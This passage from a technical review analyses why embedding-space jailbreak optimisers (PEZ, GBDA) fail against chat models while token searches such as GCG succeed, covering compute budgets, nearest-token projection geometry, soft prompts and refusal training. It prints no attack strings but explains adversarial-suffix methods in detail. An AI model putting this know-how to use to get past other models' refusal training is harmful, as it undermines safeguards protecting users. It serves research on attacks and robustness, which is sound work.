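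The losses suggest that the embedding-space attacks weren't close to succeeding. If the loss is averaged over the target tokens, as is usual in such software, PEZ's loss of 2.3 on Vicuna means that the model gave a typical target token a probability of about 10%, and a 16-token string a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. On Llama 2, the typical probability with PEZ was about 1% per token. GCG's average loss on Vicuna was 0.1, which corresponds to about 90% per token.

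The suffixes may not have caused even the few successes on harmful requests. A suffix should do best on the requests used to optimise it, but GBDA's shared suffix did slightly better on new requests than on its own 25, where a single success is 4%. The comparison doesn't include the same requests without a suffix, so Vicuna might have answered some of them anyway.

These results measure the failure but don't show where it occurred. PEZ computes its loss on real tokens, so 2.3 is the loss of actual text. Zou and colleagues don't report how low the loss would have gone if the vectors had been free to stay between tokens, so we can't tell from their figures how large the projection gap was.

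### Was the comparison fair?

Zou and colleagues gave PEZ and GBDA less computing time than GCG. With each of the two methods, they optimised 16 random starting sequences for 500 steps and kept the best result. GCG also ran for 500 steps, but tested 512 candidates at each one.

We can estimate the difference with a standard approximation, which *Claudini* (2026) uses to compare attacks. For a model with *N* parameters, not counting the embeddings, and *t* tokens of input and output, the cost in arithmetic operations is:

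forward pass = 2*Nt*, backward pass = 4*Nt*

A backward pass therefore takes as much computation as two forward passes. PEZ needs one forward and one backward pass for each of its 16 sequences at each of the 500 steps, which is equivalent to 16 × 500 × 3 = 24,000 forward passes. GBDA needs the same amount if it uses one noisy draw per sequence. At each step, GCG needs one forward and one backward pass for its gradient and another 512 forward passes to test its candidates. Its total is equivalent to 500 × 515 = 257,500 forward passes, almost 11 times as much computation as PEZ.

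Zou and colleagues gave AutoPrompt, a token-search method from 2020 that is distinct from AutoPrompt-SGD, the same number of steps and candidates as GCG. It elicited only 25% of the strings from Vicuna and 3% from Llama 2, so GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt can't come from a larger budget. But this doesn't show what PEZ or GBDA would have done with 11 times as much computation.

Implementation could matter as much as the budget. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared several of the same methods on a task from a 2023 competition. The organisers had trained a language model to output 100 specific strings, each in response to ten secret triggers, and contestants had to find inputs that produced the strings. Every problem therefore had a known solution, as in the brute-force test. The model was a version of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters,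 not a chat model.

The score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the output matched the target string. PEZ scored 0.052 and GBDA 0.056, but GCG's published code scored only slightly higher, at 0.068. ARCA's published code scored 0.358. The winning team, which also used GCG, scored 0.987.

A score near 0.05 on this task is weak evidence that an algorithm can't do better. Maloyan and colleagues report that most contestants scored close to 1, and that even simple evolutionary searches without gradients were good enough. Contestants could also exploit features of the competition. One team found that a search ran much faster if it started from a trigger that already worked for a different string.

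Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the model generated before scoring could alter an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%. GCG succeeded on 56% of individual harmful requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat in Zou and colleagues' test, but on 31.8% in *HarmBench*. GBDA scored low in both 2023 papers, but the tasks were different, so the figures shouldn't be averaged or ranked against each other.

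The best evidence comes from two 2026 studies that gave every method the same amount of computation. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) tested 14 attacks on four recent chat models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two of Google's Gemma models. Each attack had to find a 20-token suffix for each of 15 harmful requests, with three random starts per request. The limit was 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly as many as one original GCG run used. By the estimate above, that is enough for about 86,000 PEZ updates, compared with 8,000 in Zou and colleagues' test.

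Even with the extra computation, PEZ and GBDA trailed most of the other attacks when Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked them by the lowest loss each reached. GCG's average rank was about 4.5 out of 14. A method that tests random replacement tokens without using gradients averaged about 5, which was also better than PEZ and GBDA. The order of the methods was largely the same with less computation, and it closely matched their order by success in getting harmful replies.

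*Claudini* used a purer test of optimisation. Its main subject is attack algorithms designed by AI agents, but it also measures 33 existing methods. Each had to find 15 tokens that made a model output ten randomly chosen tokens, with a budget of 10¹⁷ operations. Random targets prevent an attack from benefiting from a string that the model is already inclined to produce. These are the average losses across five models, along with those on Llama-2-7B:

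| Method | Average over five models | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 4.15 |
| ARCA | 7.11 | 9.51 |
| GBDA | 11.01 | 12.15 |
| PEZ | 11.21 | 10.86 |

Judging by their size, the losses appear to be averages per token. If so, PEZ and GBDA achieved almost nothing on Llama-2-7B, because both ended with a higher loss than the 10.4 a model would get by giving each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability. PEZ did much better on Gemma-2-2B, with a loss of 3.66, but GCG reached 1.78 on the same model.

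Neither study rules out that PEZ and GBDA might do better with other settings. Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly used the settings from the original papers, and those for GBDA were chosen for attacking classifiers. *Claudini* includes tuned results for only 12 methods, which don't include PEZ or GBDA. Geisler and colleagues got better results from GBDA by tuning it. Their own attack, which also optimises continuous weights over tokens, had an average loss of 4.44 in the *Claudini* test, almost identical to GCG's. Continuous optimisation in itself therefore doesn't explain the poor results of PEZ and GBDA.

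## Why does replacing an embedding with its nearest token undo the attack?

Free vectors can succeed where real tokens struggle, even when the loss is the same and the goal is harmless. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tried to make models reply in German by placing 20 free vectors after each prompt and adjusting them for 150 steps to bring the model's internal activity closer to a chosen pattern. Gemma-2-2B then replied in German to 29 of 30 prompts, and Qwen3-1.7B to 28. A search over real tokens with the same objective did less well, so the restriction to real tokens limited the search.

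Wen and colleagues note that replacing a well-trained soft prompt with its nearest tokens makes the prompt much worse. Nearest-token projection relies on a token close to a good vector also being good, and this can fail even in two dimensions.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose that each embedding consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, and that the attacker's loss is

L(x, y) = (x − 1)² + 100(y − 0.4)²

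The loss is zero at (1, 0.4), and gradient descent has no trouble finding that point. The vocabulary has three tokens:

| Token | Embedding | Distance from (1, 0.4) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 16 |
| C | (1, 2) | 1.6 | 256 |
| B | (3, 0.4) | 2.0 | 4 |

Projection moves the embedding to A, the nearer token, and the loss rises from 0 to 16. Moving to B would have raised the loss only to 4, but B is five times as far away. Because of the factor of 100, a step in the *y* direction raises the loss far more than an equally long step in the *x* direction, but ordinary distance weights both directions equally.

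The same thing happens near the minimum of any smooth loss. If *e* is the optimised vector and δ is a small displacement from it, then

L(e + δ) ≈ L(e) + ½ δᵀHδ

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In the example, the curvature is 2 along *x* and 200 along *y*. An attacker could use *H* to measure distance, and in the example this would correctly pick B. In a real model, however, the formula is reliable only close to *e*, and the nearest token may be well outside that region.

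Using another measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, happens to pick B here. But if we swap the two coefficients, the loss becomes 100(x − 1)² + (y − 0.4)². The optimum and the tokens haven't moved, so cosine similarity still picks B, even though B's loss is now 400 and A's is only 0.16. Any rule that uses only the positions of the vectors selects the same token for both losses, so it can't be right for both.

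PEZ avoids a jump in the loss at the end, but it can still miss B. At both A and C, *x* is already 1, so the slope in the *x* direction is zero. If PEZ starts from either token, its updates change only *y*, and the nearest token is always A or C, so PEZ never evaluates B.

### Isolated tokens in a large space

Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and the tokens are far apart. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between tokens in eight language models. A value of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 99.9% of token pairs had a similarity between −0.1 and 0.1. The similarity between a token and the one most similar to it averaged only 0.34, and this average ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across the eight models.

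If two embeddings have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.34, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.34) ≈ 1.15 times that length. Each is therefore closer to the zero vector than to the other. A typical token in such a model has no near neighbours in the everyday sense.

Nearest-token projection divides the space into cells, one around each token. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) calls these by their geometric name, Voronoi cells. The projection maps every vector in a cell to the same token, whatever the vector's loss. In the three-token example, A's cell contains both (1, 0.4), where the loss is 0, and (1, −5), where the loss is 2,916.

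A vector can move enough to change its effect on the model while its original token is still the nearest one. *EmbedGrad* (2025) adjusted the embeddings of written prompts to improve them, and found that each vector still matched its original token best. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) perturbed embeddings on six tasks, and nearest-token recovery returned the original tokens every time. In both cases, replacing each vector with its nearest token would restore the starting text and lose the whole improvement.

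Both studies made fairly small changes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares the size of such changes with the gaps between tokens in BERT-tiny, a very small model. Turning a typical token into its nearest neighbour requires changing at least one number in its embedding by 0.106, or by 0.030 for the closest pair in the vocabulary. The study's perturbations changed each number by no more than 0.001 or 0.002.

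Vectors that an attacker allows to move freely can end up far from every token. Bailey et al. (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language. At that distance, the nearest token may be only slightly nearer than thousands of others. For example, if a vector has the same length as the tokens and is perpendicular to one of them, the distance between the two is 1.41 times that length. If its cosine similarity to another token is 0.1, the distance to that token is 1.34 times that length, only 5% less. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found that the distances between vocabulary vectors in Pythia do have similar values.

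When the distances are this similar, the length of a token's embedding can decide which token is nearest. Jia and colleagues show that Euclidean distance can favour a shorter embedding over one that points in the right direction. For example, if one token's embedding is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 0.5), the vector (0.3, 0) points in exactly the same direction as the first but is closer to the second, at a distance of 0.58 rather than 0.70.

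Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, found a related effect by accident. They clustered the token embeddings of GPT models and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. They kept getting the same handful of strange tokens, which had no apparent connection with the clusters and rarely belonged to them. Many of these tokens were close to the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. Replacing an optimised vector near this average with its nearest token could therefore produce one of the same few tokens, whatever the attacker's target was.

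Nearby tokens aren't always related in meaning, either. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) found that a token's neighbours in GPT-2 often share some of its letters but not its meaning. In Lester and colleagues' soft prompts for T5, by contrast, the five tokens nearest to a learned vector formed tight groups of related words, and the task's labels were often among the neighbours. Nearby tokens can therefore be a clue to what a vector does, but a token on the right topic may still have a high loss, as A does in the example. Lester and colleagues also found that several vectors in a long prompt often had the same nearest token, so projection would replace these different vectors with repetitions of one token.

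### Why mixtures have the same problem

A continuous relaxation allows only mixtures of real tokens, but the projection gap remains. In the three-token example, a mixture of 80% A and 20% C gives

0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 2) = (1, 0.4)

This is the optimum, with a loss of 0, but A alone has a loss of 16 and C alone has a loss of 256. The mixture works because A's *y* value is too low and C's is too high, and the two errors cancel. B, the best single token, has zero weight. If the attacker keeps the token with the largest weight, they get A. If they draw a token at random according to the weights, the average loss is 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 256 = 64.

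GBDA is designed to prevent this by using Gumbel-softmax, whose draws at a low temperature are nearly single tokens. But the draws look like this even when the underlying probabilities are spread across several tokens. With probabilities of 80% for token A and 20% for token C, about four draws in five are close to A and the rest are close to C, although the optimisation hasn't converged on either. Geisler and colleagues point out that Gumbel-softmax by itself doesn't force or encourage the probabilities to concentrate on one token.

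Only the loss can push the optimisation towards a single token. In the example, it does so to some extent at a low temperature, because the draws have an average loss of about 64, and moving all the probability to B would reduce it to 4. If two tokens worked equally well, however, the average loss would be the same for any split between them.

At a high temperature, the pressure can disappear because each draw is a blend whose proportions change only a little with the noise. At a temperature of 10, a suitable blend of A and C has an average loss of about 0.3, so the optimiser would choose it over B. An 80:20 blend at this temperature requires A's score to be about 14 higher than C's. When the attacker then draws real tokens from the ordinary softmax of these scores, almost every draw is A, which has a loss of 16.

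A low temperature therefore narrows the gap but does not guarantee a good token. This is consistent with Gaiński and Bałazy's finding that GBDA's loss rose relatively little after conversion to tokens.

### Errors at several positions

The examples so far have a single position, but an adversarial suffix may have 20, and in a transformer these affect each other through attention. Each attention layer updates the vector at one position with a weighted sum of information from other positions, and the weights depend on how well the vectors match. Replacing one input vector therefore changes both the information it provides and how much weight it receives, while the optimiser had adjusted the other 19 vectors to work with the old one.

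We can extend the earlier approximation to several positions. If projection moves the vector at position *i* by δ_i, the loss rises by about

½ Σᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ_{i<j} δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

The first sum contains the damage from each replacement on its own, and the second contains the interactions between pairs of replacements. With 20 positions, the first sum has 20 terms and the second has 190. Interactions can raise or lower the loss, but nearest-token projection doesn't account for any of them because it chooses each token separately.

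A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two positions each hold a single number, *a* and *b*, and the loss is (1 − ab)². The optimiser has found a = b = 1, where the loss is 0, but the only tokens are 0.7 and 1.4.

The token nearest to 1 is 0.7. Replacing only *a* raises the loss to 0.09, and replacing both raises it to (1 − 0.49)² = 0.26, almost three times as much. If the attacker instead replaces *a* first and then optimises *b* again, the best value for *b* is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The nearest token is 1.4, which gives a final loss of (1 − 0.98)² = 0.0004. MANGO fixes one token at a time, so it benefits from this kind of compensation.

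Sampling each position separately can cause the same problem. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" would both work as a two-token prompt, and the optimiser gives each city's token a probability of one half at each position. Half of the samples will be "New Angeles" or "Los York", even though every token in them belongs to a working prompt.

Ordinary text generation provides similar evidence. LLaCO, a model by Jia and colleagues, writes text by refining continuous vectors and then converting a block of them into tokens all at once. It solved 80.7% of the school maths problems in GSM8K with blocks of 4 tokens, 71.0% with blocks of 8, and 48.1% with blocks of 16. Jia and colleagues attribute the decline to the model having to choose more interdependent tokens together. Some of the decline may also come from running the model with block sizes other than its default of 4.

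### Attempts to close the gap

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, tested projection on a soft prompt with only one vector, so errors could not build up across positions. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They placed the vector in front of maths problems and optimised it to make words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely after each reasoning step, so that the model would never reach an answer. The model ran to the 4,000-token limit on all 50 problems with the vector, and on only one without it.

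When Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector with its nearest token, the loss typically returned to its level before training, so this one replacement undid the attack. They ran several more tests to find out why this happened and whether they could prevent it.

In one test, they trained two vectors from different random starting points and measured the loss along the straight line between them:

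e(α) = (1 − α)e₁ + αe₂

The loss stayed low near both ends of the line between the two vectors, so each vector could move a little and still work. Replacing each point on the line with its nearest token made the loss high everywhere, including at the two ends. So the vectors had not merely stopped slightly short of a good token on that line. The test is narrow, though, because neighbouring points can share the same nearest token, and the line may cover only a few tokens.

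Next, they tried to make the vector more tolerant of changes by adding Gaussian noise to it at every training step, so that it had to work over a whole region. Training still succeeded with a noise level of 0.2, about ten times the standard deviation of the numbers in the model's embedding table (about 0.02). After projection, however, the loss was high at every noise level they tried.

Zhang and colleagues also projected the vector to its nearest token every 300 steps and then continued training from that token. The loss jumped at each projection and came down again afterwards, but the jumps didn't get steadily smaller. The training settings may help to explain this. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, which typically changes each number in the vector by at most about 0.001 per step. In 300 steps, a number could therefore move by about 0.3, or 15 times the standard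 deviation of the embedding table. That is far enough for the vector to leave the token and find another solution between tokens.

Zhang and colleagues tried several changes to the method, but none produced a token prompt that preserved the attack. They measured distance with cosine similarity and with the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the numbers. They also compressed the embeddings with principal component analysis before looking for the nearest token. A longer prompt of ten vectors recovered faster after each projection, but the jumps in the loss remained large.

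### Distance or direction?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the nearest token is often farther from the vector than the vector can move before the attack fails. The noise test makes this hard to accept if that limit is the same in every direction.

This model's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions. Noise with a standard deviation of σ in each dimension has a total length of about

σ√4096 = 64σ

At the highest noise level, 0.2, the random change has a length of about 12.8. By the same calculation, a typical token embedding has a length of about 1.3, given a standard deviation of 0.02. The vector could therefore still work after random changes about ten times as long as a token embedding. If the vector was about as long as a token embedding, its nearest token can't have been more than 2.6 away. Projection would then have moved the vector much less than the noise did, yet it still destroyed the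 attack.

A likely explanation is that the direction of the change matters more than its length, though this is inferred from the geometry and Zhang and colleagues did not measure it. In 4,096 dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction. If only a few directions matter to the attack, almost all of the noise falls in directions that don't matter. Noise with a total length of 12.8 typically moves the vector by only 0.2 along any one useful direction.

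If the optimiser started at a token's embedding and moved the vector to make the attack work, projecting it back to that token reverses the whole movement. If the nearest token is a different one, projection replaces the combination of numbers that the optimiser found with numbers that weren't chosen for the attack. The useful part of that combination survives only if the new token's embedding happens to contain it.

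Suppose the attack depends on the vector's value in one direction, which the optimiser has raised from 0 to 1, and works as long as that value stays above 0.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 takes it below 0.5 only 0.6% of the time. If the nearest token has a value of 0 in that direction, projection makes the attack fail every time. If the vector has length 1 and the token has length 1.3, they could be only 1.6 apart.

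Researchers have found the same contrast between random and chosen changes in image classifiers and other networks. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) showed that if the boundary between two classes is close to flat, a classifier can tolerate random noise about √d times as large as the smallest change that would alter its answer, where *d* is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 64 times as large. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) found that classifiers could withstand large random changes and still fail after small chosen ones, and that adding noise during training helped only marginally, if at all, against the chosen changes. Training with noise may likewise have done little to protect Zhang and colleagues' vector against projection.

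Jia and colleagues also found that random noise has little effect on which token is nearest. They added noise to token embeddings in a model with 4,096 dimensions and ranked all the tokens by cosine similarity to the result. The noise had to be about 11 times as long as the embedding before the original token lost first place in 10% of cases. In their analysis, this threshold grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

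The explanation based on distance could still be right if the optimised vector was very long. Noise of a fixed size has less effect on a longer vector, so training with noise may have encouraged the vector to grow. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, each number in the vector could have moved by about 1, so the whole vector could have moved by up to 64. The nearest token might then have been further away than the noise reached.

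An experiment could separate the two explanations. The attacker would move a working vector part of the way towards its nearest token, then return to the original vector and move it the same distance in many random directions. If the loss rose sharply only on the way to the token, direction would be the cause. If it rose about as much in the random directions, distance alone could explain the failure.

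### Does any text have the same effect?

A failed projection doesn't show whether the method chose the wrong token or whether no token would have worked. For a single vector, running the model with each of the about 128,000 tokens in its Llama 3 vocabulary would answer the question. If any token gave a low loss, then nearest-token projection chose the wrong one. A 20-token prompt has too many possible combinations to test them all.

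Some effects of soft prompts may be impossible to produce with any text. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found that soft prefixes could change a network's internal activity in ways that real tokens could not. The prefixes were effective even on untrained networks. In such cases, a better projection method would still not fully reproduce the soft prompt's effect.

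In other cases, text can reproduce at least part of a free vector's effect, although ordinary prompts don't. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, added a new token to three language models and trained its embedding, starting from a copy of the embedding for "thing". They then trained the models on examples of bad advice, always labelled with the new token, so that the models would give such advice mainly when the token was present. Finally, they removed the token so that no user could type it.

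Africa and Holmes tried 21 typed prompts to bring back the behaviour in advice on extreme sports and finance, including descriptions of the behaviour and strings that looked like the missing token. None raised the danger score, which runs from 0 to 1, more than 0.02 above the original model's. They then used GCG, which doesn't rely on nearness to a vector. On Gemma, it found text that brought the behaviour back almost as strongly as in models trained with an ordinary English label. It was about half as effective on OLMo and failed on Qwen.

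## Was model size the cause?

In 2021, GBDA made small classifiers mislabel most of the texts it altered, but in 2023 it failed almost completely against Vicuna and Llama 2. These chat models were much larger, which could explain the failure, but three other things had also changed. The attacker now needed the model to produce a particular string instead of any wrong label, the models had learned to refuse harmful requests, and the chat software placed a marker between the attacker's tokens and the reply.

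No study changed these factors one at a time, but several tests of GBDA combine them in different ways. Two of the most useful are in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ARCA and compared it with GBDA.

| Test of GBDA | Model | Attacker's goal | Refusal training | Marker before reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
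| Guo and colleagues | GPT-2 | Any wrong news topic | No | No | Accuracy cut from 94.8% to 6.6% |
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, 762 million parameters | Exact three-token string | No | No | Under 1% success |
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Exact string of one to three tokens | No | No | Almost no successes |
| Carlini and colleagues | GPT-2 | Short phrase anywhere in the reply | No | Yes | 16% success at best |
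| Zou and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Exact string, 16 tokens on average | Yes | Yes | 0% success |

GBDA had already failed on GPT-2 when the goal was a target string.

### A harder task on a small model

Jones and colleagues collected 992 toxic phrases of one to three tokens from online comments. For each phrase, the attack had to find a prompt of two to eight tokens that made the model produce exactly that phrase when it always chose its most probable next token. The prompt couldn't contain any of the phrase's tokens, so the attack couldn't succeed by getting the model to repeat part of the prompt.

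Making GPT-2 output a specific three-token string is much harder than changing a classifier's label, because at each of the three steps the right token must outscore 50,256 others.

Because some of the phrases may have been impossible to produce with any prompt, Jones and colleagues also calculated success rates using only the phrases for which at least one method had found a working prompt. For three-token phrases on GPT-2, GBDA succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt and 58% for ARCA. In a second test, with the names of the 100 US senators as targets, GBDA never exceeded 5%, while ARCA averaged 72% on GPT-2 and 58% on GPT-J.

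The attack differed from the classifier attacks in more than its goal. Guo and colleagues had started from a complete text and could try up to 100 samples, while Jones and colleagues started from random tokens and took only the most probable token at each position. These choices may account for some of GBDA's poor performance, but none of it can come from refusal training or chat formatting.

GPT-J is almost eight times as large as GPT-2 Large, and all three methods did worse on it. Size could be the reason, but the two models were also trained on different data, and GBDA's success rate on longer phrases was already close to zero on GPT-2.

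A cleaner test of the task keeps the model fixed. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, used a model with only 33 million parameters and tried to recover the exact input, up to ten random tokens long, from the model's output. In one version, the search could use the model's scores for every possible next token. In the other, it had only the 25 tokens that the model wrote. These are the percentages of inputs that each method recovered exactly, with roughly equal computing time:

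| Method | From all next-token scores | From 25 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |

On the same model, PEZ beat GCG with one kind of target but not with the other. Exact recovery is stricter than an attack requires, because several inputs can produce the same text and an attacker would accept any of them. The results still show that a method's ranking can depend on the information in the target.

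Skapars and colleagues also tested their method, which optimises weighted mixtures of tokens, on models of different sizes. It recovered 76.2% of six-token inputs from a GPT-2 with 85 million parameters and 71.4% from one with 1.5 billion. But in the Qwen2.5 family, the rate fell from 35.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 14.0% at 3 billion. The task did not involve refusing requests, so size, or something that changes with it, may make the search harder in some families.

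### The marker before the reply

Carlini and colleagues attribute the lower success rates in their own experiment to the marker, which was absent from Jones and colleagues' tests.

Carlini and colleagues' results for GPT-2 don't fit this explanation well. They put ARCA's success rate in the earlier work at under 40%, but with the marker in place it reached 84%. GBDA also did better with the marker than it had on three-token phrases without one. Both attacks probably did better because Carlini and colleagues allowed 30 tokens instead of at most eight and scored the replies more generously. Their results for tokens placed before the question suggest that text between the attacker's tokens and the output may still make an attack harder. But the marker can't be the main cause, because GBDA failed without one.

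### Soft prompts that project to any text

Size might also matter indirectly. If the nearest tokens become a worse guide to a vector's effect as models grow, projection would fail more often on larger models even on the same task.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, studied how much the nearest tokens reveal about a soft prompt. They chose a text that had nothing to do with a task, then trained a soft prompt to perform the task while staying close to the embeddings of that text. For a soft prompt with vectors *p*₁ to *p*_L and a text with token embeddings *t*₁ to *t*_L, they minimised

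ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p) + γ · (1/L) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − tᵢ‖²

The first term, ℓ(p), is the ordinary loss on the task. The second is the average squared distance from the chosen text, and γ controls how much it counts. With γ = 0, this is ordinary soft-prompt training. With a very large γ, the soft prompt would be almost identical to the text and do the task badly. Most experiments used γ = 0.01, and each soft prompt started at the embeddings of the text.

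The model was GPT-2 Large, and the tasks were five kinds of text classification. There were 62 unrelated texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large collection of training text. After training, they replaced each vector with the token whose embedding had the highest dot product with it, and measured how many words the result shared with the chosen text:

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, soft prompt tied to unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
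|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

Averaged over the five tasks, the overlap was 94%, which usually means that one word differs, and accuracy fell by 1.4% of its original value. One soft prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews about as well as an ordinary soft prompt, although its nearest tokens formed a line of code.

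Tying the soft prompt to a correct description of the task didn't help either. Accuracy fell by 1.6% on average, about the same as for the unrelated texts.

Very short prompts were an exception. With four tokens, the overlap was below 60% on the news task, probably because the optimiser had too few vectors to satisfy both terms. With 14 or more tokens, the overlap was close to 100% and accuracy hardly fell. A typical adversarial suffix has 20 tokens, which is within this range.

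Khashabi and colleagues explain these results in two steps. First, each token has a whole cell of vectors that project to it. They prove this for any true distance by showing that if the nearest other embedding is *d* away, the cell contains every vector within *d*/2 of the token's own embedding. The dot product is not a true distance, but any token that some vector projects to still has a whole cell, because multiplying that vector by a positive number doesn't change which dot product is highest.

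The second step is that a deep network can respond very differently to inputs that are close together. The vectors around one token can therefore include some that sort news, some that grade reviews and some that do neither. This part is an intuition, not a proof, and the evidence for it includes a comparison of four sizes of GPT-2 on the two-grade film reviews:

| Parameters | Loss of accuracy when tied to unrelated text |
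|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.2% |
| 355 million and 774 million | 0.5–0.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.2% |

Keeping a soft prompt close to the unrelated text reduced performance less on larger models, so the nearest tokens there were a slightly worse guide to what the prompt did. But even on the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, performance fell by only 1.2%. Projection was already unreliable on that model, and the remaining change with size is too small to explain why attacks worked in 2021 and failed in 2023.

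An attacker can't make projection reliable by requiring the nearest tokens to be readable. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a search which rewards both useful vectors and readable nearest tokens can score well on both and still return text irrelevant to the task. They make the same argument about mixtures of tokens. PEZ avoids this problem because it measures the loss on the tokens themselves.

They also doubted that gradients could find a meaningful input that makes a question-answering model produce a chosen answer, such as "Joe Biden". But they cited GBDA and T-PGD as cases where gradients remain useful, because those attacks make small, restricted changes to an existing text. This distinction fits the later results for GBDA.

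The experiment was not an attack, since the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and no refusal training, and each soft prompt was optimised for a whole dataset rather than to force one particular output. The second term in the loss also deliberately kept the vectors near the chosen text. The experiment therefore shows that misleading soft prompts exist near almost any text, but not how often an ordinary attack ends at one. The published accuracies are for the vectors, not the texts they project to, so they don't measure the projection gap.

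### Chat models of several sizes

Mazeika and colleagues tested PEZ and GBDA on six families of chat models, each in at least two sizes. The overall scores below cover 400 harmful requests. The last column gives the success rate of the plain request, with no attack at all:

| Model | PEZ | GBDA | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
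| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 19.8% | 19.0% | 24.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 15.8% | 14.3% | 19.8% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 32.3% | 29.8% | 18.8% |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 28.5% | 26.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 13.2% | 12.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 11.3% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Koala 7B | 42.3% | 50.6% | 38.3% |
| Koala 13B | 46.1% | 52.7% | 27.3% |
| Orca 2 7B | 37.4% | 36.1% | 39.0% |
| Orca 2 13B | 35.7% | 33.4% | 44.5% |

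Both attacks' success rates varied by less than 5 percentage points across model sizes within a family. The differences between families were far larger. PEZ succeeded in 42.3% of attempts on Koala 7B but only 1.8% on Llama 2 7B, which is the same size. Across all their attacks, Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within families, and concluded that training data and methods matter much more.

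The one exception was requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Attacks with these requests succeeded more often on the largest models, probably because smaller models couldn't recite the text even when they didn't refuse. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the 400, so the overall scores may slightly overstate how vulnerable the largest models are.

The last column raises a more serious problem with using these scores to judge PEZ and GBDA. On 6 of the 13 models, both attacks did worse than sending the harmful request alone. Their scores on those models mostly reflect how readily the model answers harmful requests without an attack, and adding the optimised tokens seems to have made the models less likely to comply. Similar scores across model sizes could therefore mean only that the models were similarly likely to answer such requests anyway.

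Subtracting the plain-request score from PEZ's score gives a rough estimate of what PEZ added. This difference rose from 4.0 points at 7B to 18.8 at 13B in Koala, but fell from 13.5 to 9.2 in Baichuan 2 and stayed within about one point of zero from 7B to 70B in Llama 2. It shows no consistent trend with size, although only a strong trend would be detectable with two or three sizes per family.

The same tests show how much refusal training matters at a fixed size. Zephyr 7B and R2D2 both started from Mistral 7B, but Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 to refuse harmful requests while repeatedly attacking it with GCG. PEZ scored 62.5% on Zephyr and 2.9% on R2D2, and GBDA scored 62.8% and 0.2%. Plain requests succeeded about 66% of the time on Zephyr and 14.2% on R2D2. The two models differed in some other training steps, but refusal training is by far the most likely reason for a gap this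 large. PEZ and GBDA did no better than the plain request on either model, so their high scores on Zephyr weren't due to the optimisation.

The effect of size may also depend on refusal training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that larger classifiers without safety training were not consistently harder to attack by token search, but that larger safety-trained Qwen2.5 models were more robust than smaller ones.

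### The same optimisers on pictures

If the task matters, PEZ should compare better with GCG when the goal is something other than a target string. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the two methods in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024). They used the task that Wen and colleagues first used PEZ for, which is finding a text prompt that matches a picture. They did not test GBDA.

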